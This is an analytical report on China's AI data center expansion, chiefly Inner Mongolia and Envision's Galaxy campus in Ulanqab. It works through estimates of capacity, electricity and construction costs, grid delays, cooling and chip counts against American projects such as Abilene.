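The surplus in western China may be a smaller share of the country's AI computing than readers assume. The west has 32.6% of that computing and the east has 55.9%, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Even if half of the western capacity were idle, that would be about 16% of the national total.

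Much of the capacity is also new. AI computing grew 177% in the year to June 2026, so about 64% of it was less than a year old, if owners retired little. A new hall can take a year to fill, so some of today's unused space may be normal for an industry growing this fast. To distinguish it from a lasting surplus, we would need figures by region and by year of opening.

| Main cause of the empty space | Where it would be | What would happen next |
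|---|---|---|
| Retail-first history | old, low-power halls in and near big cities | little change without conversion |
| Local government projects | AI centers opened in 2023–2025, many of them inland | some improvement if they find inference customers |
| Normal filling time | the newest halls in every region | most fill within about a year |

The state already has much of the data to fill in such a table. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July that a single live database used by the National Data Administration covered 70% of the country's computing resources and displayed each center's operating status. SemiAnalysis could fill in part of the table too, by using its data on each building to publish the unleased share by year of opening. It could do this without naming any customers, though the figures would not show how heavily the chips are used.

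## Why is construction moving to Inner Mongolia, and what limits it there?

Developers are building in Inner Mongolia because it has cheap electricity, cold air and open land within 350 km of Beijing, and because national policy steers large data centers to regions like it. The main limit so far seems to be how long it takes to connect a site to the grid. More than half of the data center capacity planned in China is now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). These regions still have far fewer running data centers than the east, but BloombergNEF expects them to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028.

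### What does Eastern Data, Western Compute require?

The policy designates eight hubs. Three are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the others are Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Within the hubs, the government has marked out ten clusters for large campuses, according to the developer site BestHub.

钛媒体's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* reported in September 2026 that more than 80% of China's AI computing was in the eight hubs. That is weak evidence of a move inland, because the figure includes the three coastal hubs. Only about a third of the country's AI computing was in the west in June.

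A 2024 action plan by the state planning agency and other departments, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, limits PUE to 1.2 for new data centers in the hubs and 1.25 for large new sites elsewhere. Both limits continue under the plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity*.

New hub sites must also get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. An operator can connect directly to a wind or solar farm, or buy green certificates, which represent renewable power generated elsewhere. With enough certificates, a data center can draw coal power on a windless night and still meet the target, so the renewable share of the electricity it uses may be below 80%.

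The plan is also meant to prevent more empty halls. If a city's data centers have been open for over a year and have equipment in less than 50% of their racks, the city should "in principle" plan no new clusters or large projects. BloombergNEF adds that large projects now need national approval before construction starts.

### Does the distance matter?

The government wants computing work that can tolerate a delay to move west. Ye gives offline analysis and backup storage as examples, and BloombergNEF adds AI model training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the campus, so the distance to users hardly matters. Self-driving cars need answers quickly and are supposed to get them from data centers in the east.

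Ulanqab is close enough to Beijing to do much of the urgent work too. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so the shortest possible round trip takes

700 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 3.5 milliseconds.

The actual delay is 4 milliseconds, according to Chen Yangyuan in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds to write each one, so a user in Beijing would not notice the distance. Even a user in Guangzhou, roughly 2,000 km away, would wait only about 20 milliseconds longer for the first word. Automated share trading and some online games are more sensitive to delay.

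Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's AI data center in Ulanqab, nevertheless expects training to move west for cheap energy and inference to move east to be near users, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) describes Ulanqab as suitable for real-time inference as well. The delay figures support Xinhua's view for users in and around Beijing.

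### How much does a tenant save?

Wang told Chen that cheap electricity was the decisive reason for choosing Ulanqab, where it costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour (kWh). At a PUE of 1.2 and with every computer at full load, a 100 MW site uses 1.05 billion kWh a year. If the same site would pay 0.65 yuan in an eastern city, the saving is

1.05 billion kWh × (0.65 − 0.35) yuan = 315 million yuan a year,

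or about $47 million. With the computers at 60% of full load, it would be about 190 million yuan.

The cold climate adds to the saving. Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, and VNET's data center there cools with outdoor air for nearly ten months of the year. If the eastern site had a PUE of 1.34, the national average for ultra-large facilities, it would use more electricity for the same work, and the saving would rise to about 395 million yuan.

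Wang's own estimate of the saving is higher, at 5 billion yuan a year. Caixin Global gives that figure for a 1 GW site, so a 100 MW site would save 500 million yuan. If the 1 GW is IT power and both sites are equally efficient, the other city would have to charge about 0.8 yuan per kWh for a saving that large. If the other site is an older data center with a PUE of 1.48, a price of 0.67 yuan is enough. Wang's figure is therefore plausible for a company leaving an old data center, but probably too high for one choosing between two new ones.

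An executive at the power company Huadian told China Daily (2026) that electricity makes up about half of the operating cost of computing. But operating cost excludes the purchase of the computers, which accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center. A 100 MW site with its chips costs about 26 billion yuan at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's Bayin campus. An annual saving of 315 million yuan is little more than 1% of that.

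An AI company may therefore care more about getting power on time than about its price. Wang told Caixin that the shortage in his supply chain had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply, which made Ulanqab attractive.

### How much of it exists?

Tan and colleagues count 25 GW of announced projects in Inner Mongolia, slightly more than SemiAnalysis's total for finished data centers in all of China. Most of that 25 GW has not been built yet.

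Investment totals are even harder to interpret. *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies signed 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan in Hohhot, the regional capital, on 22 August 2026. The sum includes factories for computing and electrical equipment. If all of it went into data centers, it would pay for about 9 GW of buildings at GDS's costs, or about 0.7 GW of buildings and chips at the estimated cost of the Bayin campus.

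By the official count, Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing running in August 2026, up nearly fourfold in less than two years. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The total equals about a sixth of the national figure for AI computing in June. Nearly 90% of it is in Ulanqab, which has 172,000 petaflops, and Horinger New Area in Hohhot, where Huawei has a large site, which has 150,000 in 62 computing centers.

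Electricity use gives a better idea of how much has been built. Ulanqab's internet data services used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier, according to the local statistics bureau. The average load was

4 billion kWh ÷ 4,344 hours = 0.92 GW.

That is about 8% of what the same official category used nationwide. If the city's data centers averaged 43% to 60% of their maximum draw and had a PUE of 1.2, they had about 1.3 to 1.8 GW of IT power. Ulanqab alone therefore has more than VNET's entire wholesale business, but far less than the 25 GW announced for the region.

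| Figure | Area | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Inner Mongolia | announced projects |
| 186 billion yuan | Inner Mongolia | 12 projects signed in August 2026 |
| over 500 billion yuan | Ulanqab | 84 projects attracted by the end of 2025 |
| 363,000 petaflops | Inner Mongolia | computing in August 2026 |
| 0.92 GW | Ulanqab | average electrical load, first half of 2026 |

The local authorities expect the city's computing industry to use 9 billion kWh in 2026, up from 4.3 billion in 2025. That implies an average load of about 1.1 GW in the second half of the year, so data centers are coming into operation, though much more slowly than the announcements suggest. In the Chahar High-Tech Zone, developers had 22 projects under construction in the autumn.

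### Is China "largely free of power constraints"?

Everlyn and colleagues make this claim in their September article. As evidence of the effort behind it, they report that the national grid companies spent 24% more than planned in 2021–2025. The plan for 2026–2030 adds another 40%, for a total of over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion), or about 1 trillion yuan a year.

China also has plenty of electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Tian and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*), and it aims to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030. If developers finished every project on SemiAnalysis's lists, the buildings could draw roughly 99 GW, so a national shortage of power plants is unlikely to stop construction.

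A single site may still have to wait for its power line and the substation that lowers the voltage to be approved and built. Yang Kun, who helps run Envision's data center business, told Yicai that an AI data center takes six to nine months once its design is final, while an ordinary grid connection often takes 12 to 24 months. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) cites similar figures from Shanghai Securities News, whose industry sources said that a hall takes four to five months to build and its substation takes about 18 months to approve.

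Yang's company sells power systems, so he has a reason to emphasize the problem. But BloombergNEF, which doesn't sell them, also found that grid infrastructure takes longer to build than the data center in some parts of China.

If a developer applied for a grid connection on the day work started, a hall built in nine months could stand without power for another nine. The developer could avoid this delay by applying long before building, or by choosing a site where the local government already has a substation. Fast construction is therefore compatible with a slow grid, because the construction time excludes any months spent waiting for a connection before work starts.

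Sean's article also reports that only 13.6% of AI computing projects are running. The figure appears alongside China Mobile's plan to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027, but it covers projects across the country, not China Mobile's in particular. It comes from the research firm CINNO, which found that in the third quarter of 2026, 13.6% of projects by value had been delivered or were running, while 71.6% were still in planning or preparation.

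The national total behind that percentage is 728.8 billion yuan, as 金融界's *机构：第三季度中国智能算力中心产业投资额同比增长34.4%* (2026) also reported. This is 78% of what Rhodium Group expects China to spend on AI in all of 2026, so CINNO is probably adding up the full value of planned projects instead of money spent during the quarter. A planned project may lack a tenant, a loan or chips, so the 13.6% is not evidence that the others are waiting for substations.

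AI data centers also put an unusual strain on the grid. A manager at Siemens told Yicai that power use during training can drop to 25% of its normal level while the computers prepare data, then jump back to full load. The grid company in northern Hebei, which borders Ulanqab, measured instantaneous swings of up to 10 MW from a single gigawatt-scale data center. Several such sites together could swing by more than 100 MW. More than half of that area's electricity generation is already renewable, which also fluctuates, so steadying the supply requires spending on batteries and other equipment.

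China is still much better placed than many other countries. In advanced economies, a new transmission line can take four to eight years, according to International Energy Agency figures that Tian and Wen cite. But "largely free" is too strong, because developers in China may wait one or two years for a connection. SemiAnalysis seems to recognize this. In November, Tan and colleagues promised a report on what limits construction in Inner Mongolia, "from power to land and water". It had not appeared by early December.

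### Can data centers use up the surplus wind and solar power?

Inner Mongolia has more wind power than its industry and population can use. When wind and solar farms produce more than the power lines can carry, grid operators tell them to cut their output, which is called curtailment. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that the government now wants computing to absorb some of this surplus. He points out that the largest data center clusters are in the regions with the most curtailment, and that the energy plan published in June treats computing as a source of electricity demand.

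The plan's preferred tool is the "green direct connection", a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm to a nearby customer. In May, the government gave computing priority for such projects, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules on direct connections, but they had approved only 12 such projects for computing, according to 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026).

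Ulanqab's government is also creating a larger project, a zero-carbon industrial park in the Chahar zone. A local official told Xinhua that the surrounding area has room for about 10 GW of wind and solar capacity. That capacity could generate more than 30 billion kWh a year, over three times what the city's computing industry expects to use in 2026, which in theory would cover several years of growth.

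It would not be enough for the announced data centers. If all 25 GW of them in Inner Mongolia ran at full load with a PUE of 1.2, they would use 263 billion kWh a year and need about 88 GW of wind and solar plants with the same yield. At half load, they would need 44 GW.

Yearly totals also don't show whether power is available when it is needed. A wind farm's output can fall to almost nothing for a day, while a data center needs power at every hour. An earlier Caixin Global article estimated in 2025 that direct supply from wind, solar and storage could meet up to 40% of a large data center's needs, leaving the grid and its coal plants to provide the rest. The Ulanqab park is aiming for more than 80%, so either batteries have become much cheaper since then or its planners are optimistic.

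One proposed solution is for data centers to follow the wind. Hu Xingzan, an Envision engineer, suggests separating urgent inference from training jobs that can wait, and charging less for tokens when power is plentiful. The cost of the chips makes this unattractive. If the 26 billion yuan site from the earlier example lasts five years, it loses value at a rate of almost 600,000 yuan an hour. The electricity for that hour costs

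120,000 kWh × 0.35 yuan = 42,000 yuan.

Pausing work to save electricity would waste about 14 yuan of equipment for every yuan saved, so it makes sense mainly for chips that would otherwise be largely idle, such as those in the underused local AI centers.

Data centers can therefore reduce the surplus by using power around the clock near the wind farms that generate it, but they are poor at absorbing sudden peaks. Their effect on the national surplus also depends on how fast they grow. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, about 6% of China's electricity, while BloombergNEF forecasts 329 billion kWh for data centers. BloombergNEF's forecast is easier to believe, because even Wood Mackenzie's, which is lower than the official one, would require developers to finish every planned data center and run it at nearly full capacity.

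### Water, farmland and work

CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026), based on a visit to drought-prone Ulanqab, reports that data centers are replacing some of the city's potato farms. It raises the question of whether Ulanqab has enough water to sustain the boom.

Big data companies have so far used little of the city's water, according to official figures. Xinhua cites the city's water bureau as saying they used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's total. Regional rules forbid them to cool their buildings with groundwater. A technical director at VNET said his site uses only treated wastewater and sprays it only on the hottest days.

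Those figures come to about 0.36 liters per kWh. At that rate, if the computing industry grew to use all 30 billion kWh that the new wind and solar plants could supply, it would need about 11 million cubic meters of water a year. That is 2.3% of the city's present water use and about 15% of the reclaimed water it produces. Water is therefore unlikely to stop construction soon if the companies report their use honestly and the pipes for reclaimed water reach the new sites. Neither condition is certain, and the numbers come from a local government that wants more data centers and from a data center owner.

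Data centers take up little of a region this large. VNET has planned a computing cluster on 73 hectares in Ulanqab. If this is the Bayin campus, which Epoch AI expects to reach 700 MW, 25 GW of data centers at the same density would need about 26 square kilometers. But in Horinger New Area, Cottier and Bye saw on satellite images that builders had demolished villages to make room for data centers.

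Tan and colleagues write that Inner Mongolia, unlike Texas, "faces no such backlash". Open protest may be rare there, but that is poor evidence of what residents think. Texans can speak at a hearing or vote out a county official, whereas Chinese villagers risk punishment for organizing, and local newspapers rarely report it when they do.

Some residents are doing well. A woman surnamed Yin, whose family sells 10-yuan plates of food near the building sites, told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers came by every day. "How can this not be good?" she asked. Nearly 30,000 people were working on the 22 projects in the Chahar zone, about 1,400 per project. But Xinhua's reporters heard accents from all over the country, so many of the wages probably go to other provinces.

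Most of those workers will leave when the halls are finished, and a running data center employs far fewer people. Inner Mongolia's government therefore wants to be more than a "landlord of data centers" and is trying to attract equipment factories and companies that sell AI services. In August, it broke ground in Hohhot on a platform to connect foreign developers with Chinese models and computing power. Stan reports that people still dispute how much the host provinces gain.

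## How is a 100 MW data center finished within a year, and at what cost?

Large Chinese developers can build a 100 MW data center in under a year from the start of construction. Permits and power lines can add many months. The building, with its power and cooling equipment but without chips, costs about 20 million yuan ($3 million) per megawatt. That is between a fifth and a little under half of comparable American figures.

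Everlyn and colleagues write that China "routinely delivers" facilities of this size in under 12 months. GDS's contracts, which allow up to four quarters for delivery, and Yang Kun's estimate of six to nine months once a design is final both fit that claim. VNET's wholesale capacity grew by 120 MW in the third quarter of 2026, though this doesn't show how long each hall took. The best-documented case is the first phase of Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which Tan and colleagues visited in September.

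### When did work on Galaxy start?

Tan and colleagues report that Envision delivered the first 120 MW within a year. Envision (2026) announced the opening on 6 August 2026, which establishes the end date. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*, citing the trade outlet Energy Connects, separately gives 120 MW for the first phase and assigns it to two Chinese technology companies.

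The start date is harder to establish. According to the environmental filing for Galaxy's substation (2025), Envision registered the project with the local development zone on 26 January 2025, but work on the first phase had not begun when consultants wrote the filing that December. Data Center Map's directory entry, *Envision Galaxy Campus*, lists construction from April 2025 to December 2027.

| Possible starting point | Date | Time to opening |
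|---|---|---|
| Registration of the project | January 2025 | 18 months |
| Scheduled start in the directory | April 2025 | 16 months |
| Earliest start that fits "within a year" | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Earliest start that fits the filing | late December 2025 | 7 months |

Seven months would be very fast for a building of 120,000 square meters, especially with a start in midwinter. The filing may be wrong to describe the site as untouched, since a developer still waiting for environmental approval has a good reason to say so. On 25 December, technicians measured daytime noise of 61 to 64 decibels around the substation plot, just under the 65 allowed in an industrial zone. The noise may have come from construction, or only from the Envision turbine factory next door. Satellite images from the autumn of 2025 could show whether construction had already begun.

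The filing also puts the substation's opening in September 2026, a month after the campus's. Either the builders finished the substation early or Envision handed over the halls before they had their full power supply. The campus could therefore plausibly have been built within a year, but the whole project took at least 18 months.

### What does a fifth of the American cost include?

Tan and colleagues put the cost of the first phase at a fifth of the US level. Envision's announcement gives neither a cost nor a construction time. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate project* gives both but takes them from SemiAnalysis, which is therefore the only source for either figure.

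It can be tested against Abilene, the Texas campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, expected construction to cost about $12 billion without the chips, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article republished by EnergyNow (2025). Tan and colleagues describe Galaxy, with its planned 800 MW, as about the size of Abilene's core campus. On that basis, Abilene costs

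$12 billion ÷ 800 MW = $15 million per megawatt,

and a fifth of this is $3 million, or 20 million yuan. GDS pays the same for its buildings, so the claim makes sense as a cost for the building and its equipment.

The claim that building in China costs a fifth as much as in America makes no sense if chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's Bayin campus costs $38 million per megawatt with chips. If that were a fifth of the American cost, an 800 MW campus in Texas would cost about $150 billion.

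The ratio is less certain than the close match suggests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI once planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and that Microsoft has since taken an adjacent 900 MW site. If Microsoft's site replaces the expansion, the core campus has 1.2 GW, perhaps measured at the grid connection, and the cost falls to $10 million per megawatt. Lockwood, who has compiled published details of Abilene, lists one building at $292 million plus $384 million for fitting it out. If that building holds half of the initial 200 MW, it costs $6.8 million per megawatt, though such estimates may leave out equipment that the owner buys directly. GDS's $3 million is 20% of the highest estimate, 30% of the $10 million estimate and 44% of the $6.8 million estimate.

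Galaxy's budget doesn't narrow down the cost per megawatt, because it's unclear how much capacity the budget covers. Data Center Map gives the total investment in garbled units, but the parts appear to add up to 3 billion yuan. If that covers only the first 120 MW, it comes to 25 million yuan per megawatt. But the filing describes a project with a total load of 480 MW, which leaves about 400 MW for computers at a PUE of 1.2. Spread over those 400 MW, the budget is 7.5 million yuan per megawatt, too little for a complete data center at GDS's costs.

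Announced budgets can also be misleadingly high. China Telecom's new project in Shanghai has 290 MW and a budget of 25 billion yuan, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *China Telecom launches Phase II of its Lin-gang data center* (2025). That is 86 million yuan per megawatt, more than four times GDS's cost, but it probably includes a lot of computers.

### Workers, suppliers and permits

The Chahar zone around Galaxy has nearly 30,000 workers on 22 projects, or about 1,400 per project. Abilene needed more than 9,000 at its peak, and Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract them, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Abilene is larger than most of the Chahar projects and was at a different stage, so these figures don't show which country uses more labor per megawatt. The clearer difference is that Chinese developers can staff 22 sites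 at once. Electricians do 30% to 40% of the work on an American data center, and Bontigui and colleagues expect the United States to run short of them in 2027.

Cheap labor can't explain the whole difference in cost. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that the American supplier Vertiv has traditionally sold about $3.5 million of equipment per megawatt of a project. That is more than GDS pays for an entire megawatt of data center, including the building and labor, so Chinese equipment must be much cheaper too.

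Envision makes much of its own equipment, including batteries and power modules, which probably saves time because it doesn't have to wait in another manufacturer's queue. It builds wind turbines, and its affiliate Envision AESC makes batteries. For Galaxy, Envision designed the low-voltage power modules, manufactured the battery storage that smooths the load and helped design the substation. It also completed a larger project in February 2026, a 12.8 gigawatt-hour battery cluster in Inner Mongolia, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *China-based Envision launches world's largest battery energy storage system* (2026).

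It is less clear that this makes Galaxy cheaper. The turbine factory across the road helps supply the wind farms but contributes nothing to the halls. Envision may also charge its own campus less for batteries than it would charge a customer, which would lower Galaxy's reported cost without making the batteries cheaper to produce. GDS doesn't make equipment and still builds for 20 million yuan per megawatt, so a developer can reach that price without owning its suppliers. Envision's returns on the data center itself are probably low, and one of its reasons for the project may be to sell more of its own equipment and power.

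The dedicated power line addresses the tight quotas for grid connections that computing companies commonly face. Ulanqab has opened a way to approve private lines and the batteries that steady them, according to Yicai. Galaxy's substation has three high-voltage connections, one to a renewable power station and two to a switching station that links it to the wider network. The campus still needs the latter two for days without wind. Envision claims that more than 80% of the electricity is green power delivered directly, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026).

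The substation was a small job by comparison. Its budget was 60 million yuan, about 2.5% of what 120 MW would cost at GDS's rate, and it was planned to take six months with at most 20 people on site. The paperwork took longer, as the project was registered 14 months before the substation's planned start in March 2026.

Everlyn and colleagues also credit a lack of public protest for the speed of construction. Galaxy's neighbors had fewer reasons to object than the neighbors of some projects, because it stands on industrial land and the substation displaced nobody. Four households in Xiaobei village live 123 meters from the substation. The filing forbids noisy night work there, so at least on that part of the site, the builders were not supposed to save time by working around the clock.

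### Are Chinese data centers modular?

In September, Everlyn Tan, Dylan Patel and colleagues called modular data centers "the standard playbook" in China and pointed out that Tencent had deployed the third generation of its modular design in 2014. In November, Tan, Patel and colleagues wrote that Chinese data centers "rarely take a fully modular approach" because so much labor is available. They cited the September article as if the two agreed.

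The two articles can agree if they mean different things by "modular". Bontigui and colleagues distinguish modular construction from prefabrication, which covers any part that a factory makes and delivers ready to install, such as a steel beam cut to length. In modular construction, trucks deliver complete rooms or blocks, such as a finished electrical room in a steel box, and workers bolt them together. Most of a fully modular data center would arrive as modules like these.

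Galaxy combines prefabricated parts with construction on site. Its switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects high-voltage lines, sits in a prefabricated cabin of 11 by 9 meters, and its low-voltage equipment comes in modules. But workers pour the substation's foundations on site, with concrete from mixer trucks. Envision used Tencent's modular units for a small pilot data center in Chifeng, elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, so it knows how to build with them but chose a different method for its flagship.

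The November description is therefore better. Chinese developers use factory-made units for some of the equipment and assemble much of the rest on site. The contrast with America drawn in September is also too strong, since builders in Northern Virginia have used factory-made concrete panels for years and almost every American operator now buys some electrical equipment preassembled on frames.

American developers have more to gain from modular construction than Chinese developers do. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that doing the electrical work in a factory gets a hall ready for computers in about 13 months instead of 16.7, and that using modular construction throughout cuts construction time by about 36% and cost by about 8%. A Chinese developer with plenty of electricians saves less by moving their work to a factory, and may have to pay more to transport the finished rooms.

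### From the grid to the rack

Electricity reaches Galaxy's substation at 220,000 volts, and two large transformers lower it to 10,000 volts, or 10 kilovolts (kV). The electricity arrives as alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, but chips need direct current (DC) at about one volt, which flows one way.

In a conventional data center, the power then passes through several more machines:

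1. A second transformer lowers the voltage from 10 kV to a few hundred volts.
2. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, turns the AC into DC, keeps a battery charged, and turns the DC back into AC. If the grid fails, the battery takes over.
3. Power supplies at the rack turn the AC into DC again, typically at around 50 volts.
4. Small converters beside each chip lower the voltage once more.

The current changes from AC to DC, back to AC and then to DC again, and each conversion wastes some energy as heat.

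One 5 MW hall at Galaxy uses a shorter power path. A solid-state transformer takes in AC at 10 kV and sends DC at 800 volts straight to the racks. An ordinary transformer works at the grid's low frequency and needs a heavy iron core. A solid-state transformer first raises the frequency with fast electronic switches, so its core can be much smaller, and the same electronics deliver DC. The hall doesn't need a low-voltage transformer, a UPS or rectifiers, which turn AC into DC. Backup batteries can connect directly to the DC side.

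Suppose the second transformer passes on 99% of the energy it receives, the UPS 96% and the rack's power supply 97%. Together they deliver

0.99 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 92.2%.

If a solid-state transformer is 98% efficient and the remaining conversion in the rack is 98.5% efficient, the new path delivers 96.5% of the power. Supplying 100 MW of useful power would then take 103.6 MW instead of 108.5 MW. At Ulanqab's electricity price of up to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would save about 15 million yuan a year. These efficiencies are only illustrative, but they suggest a useful annual saving, though one of less than 1% of the cost of the building.

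The higher voltage also saves copper. A rack that draws 100 kW needs 2,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 125 at 800 volts, so its cables can be far thinner. The hall also needs less floor space and wiring because there are fewer machines between the grid and the rack.

The servers must accept 800 volts DC, which is easier to arrange when a landlord builds for a known tenant. Chinese operators also have long experience with DC. China Telecom started trials at 240 volts in 2007, and Alibaba introduced a system called Panama in 2018. Tan and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Chinese data centers built in the past decade run on DC, while 97% of American ones still use an AC UPS.

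The pilot hall holds only 4% of the first phase, so it can't explain why Galaxy was quick or cheap to build. It is better evidence of what Envision may do in the later phases if the new transformers prove reliable.

### Cooling without a chiller plant

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large data centers use water to carry that heat outside. Many also have a central plant of chillers, which work like big refrigerators and can make the water colder than the outdoor air. Chillers are expensive, and their compressors use a lot of power.

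Servers with liquid cooling often don't need chillers. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and the chips are so hot that warm water can carry the heat away. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can run on water at 45°C. Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so fans and radiators can cool the water. Air-cooled servers need much cooler water, because the heat has to pass from the chip to the air and then to the water. Most American data centers keep chillers to provide it.

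At Galaxy, both kinds of server share one water loop, with no central chiller plant. Tan and colleagues describe the design as common in Inner Mongolia. It works there because the outdoor air is cold enough to cool the loop by itself for most of the year. On the hottest days, the operator can spray water, as VNET does, or run small local coolers. The shared loop also lets a tenant change the mix of servers without rebuilding two separate systems.

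SemiAnalysis's *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports that analysts counted 119 chillers for roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity at xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. At the same ratio, Galaxy's first phase would have needed about 70 chillers, which Envision didn't have to buy, install or power. Doing without chillers would be harder in Texas, where summer afternoons are often hotter than 35°C. Air that hot can still cool the liquid-cooled chips but is much too hot for the air-cooled servers.

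### Galaxy and Abilene

| | Galaxy | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | up to 800 MW of IT power planned | core campus about the same size, according to Tan and colleagues |
| First stage | 120 MW | about 200 MW |
| Time for first stage | within a year, according to Tan and colleagues | 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Construction workers | average of 1,400 per project in the zone | over 9,000 at the peak |
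| Power | own wind farms, batteries and the grid | on-site gas and the grid |

Galaxy's first stage took less time than Abilene's but was smaller. Envision added 10 MW a month over one year, and Crusoe added about 13 MW a month over 15 months. If the work in Ulanqab really took seven months, Envision's rate was 17 MW a month. Measuring megawatts per month favors big sites, where crews can work on several halls at once, but these rates are weak evidence that China builds far faster than America's best developers.

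Other American projects have been faster still. SemiAnalysis says xAI reached 200 MW of cooling capacity in six months at Colossus 2, though it started with an existing warehouse. The developer QTS delivered the building for a 420 MW phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in about 11 months. These cases are exceptional. CloudHQ took 18 to 20 months to build a two-story data center in Virginia, closer to the 16.7 months that Bontigui and colleagues assume for a conventional American hall. If "routinely" is accurate, China's ordinary projects are faster than America's ordinary ones, though the fastest American projects can match them. The difference in cost is better established than the difference in speed.

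Galaxy's next phases will be a harder test. Tan and colleagues expect Envision to finish the campus by the end of 2027, which means adding 680 MW in less than 17 months, or at least 40 MW a month. The filing covers only about half the power that 800 MW of computers would need, so Envision would need approval for more.

Envision's own figure for the campus is larger still, at over 2 GW, but it isn't clear what it measures. *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW* (陆, 2026) gives it as the site's total planned power capacity. A day later, the same reporter's English article, *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026), described it as the renewable generating capacity behind the data center. Wind farms rarely run at full output, so 2 GW of wind capacity would be a reasonable match for a campus of several hundred megawatts.

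## How much AI computing do these gigawatts hold?

AI machines probably take up about a fifth of China's data center capacity. The government counted 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of June 2026. That equals about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips if officials measured it the same way as a year earlier. Huawei's machines would need 4 to 4.6 GW of the 24 GW that SemiAnalysis counts to supply that much computing. By most estimates, the United States has five to nine times as much AI computing as China, a far wider gap than the gap in gigawatts.

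SemiAnalysis gave no figure of its own for AI computing in September because its China model launched without the AI capacity layer. The best public evidence comes from satellite images, chip sales and official statistics.

### Why are megawatts a poor measure?

A data center's capacity in megawatts doesn't show what its computers do. A hall that delivers videos for Douyin can hold almost no AI chips and still have the same capacity as one that trains language models.

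Buildings that look alike can hold very different equipment. Huawei's campus in Horinger New Area, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In a satellite image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. The South zone's roofs had many more cooling towers and chillers. AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably has no powerful AI chips.

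The chips also differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers with that of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5.

This measure ignores memory and software. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 H100e. But it has fast memory, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Huawei's programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's, so H100e probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

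### Counting Huawei's chips from above

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger, published in November 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much computing a Chinese data center building holds. They left out the North zone and found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and so how much power its computers could draw. Their estimate for the four buildings totals 286 MW of IT power.

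Satellite images showed signs that three of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while a satellite records each color in turn. The fourth building was structurally complete, and Epoch AI expects it to start running in December.

The directory entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, gives only 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW once the fourth joins them. The difference from 286 MW comes from an allowance for empty racks. Local reports put rack occupancy in the New Area at about 76%, and

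286 MW × 76% = 217 MW.

No satellite can see the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips start work four months after their sale, and used the sales mix at each date to fill the buildings. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At roughly a third of an H100 for each 910B, the conversion is

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 = about 82,500 H100e.

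Their own figure is 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

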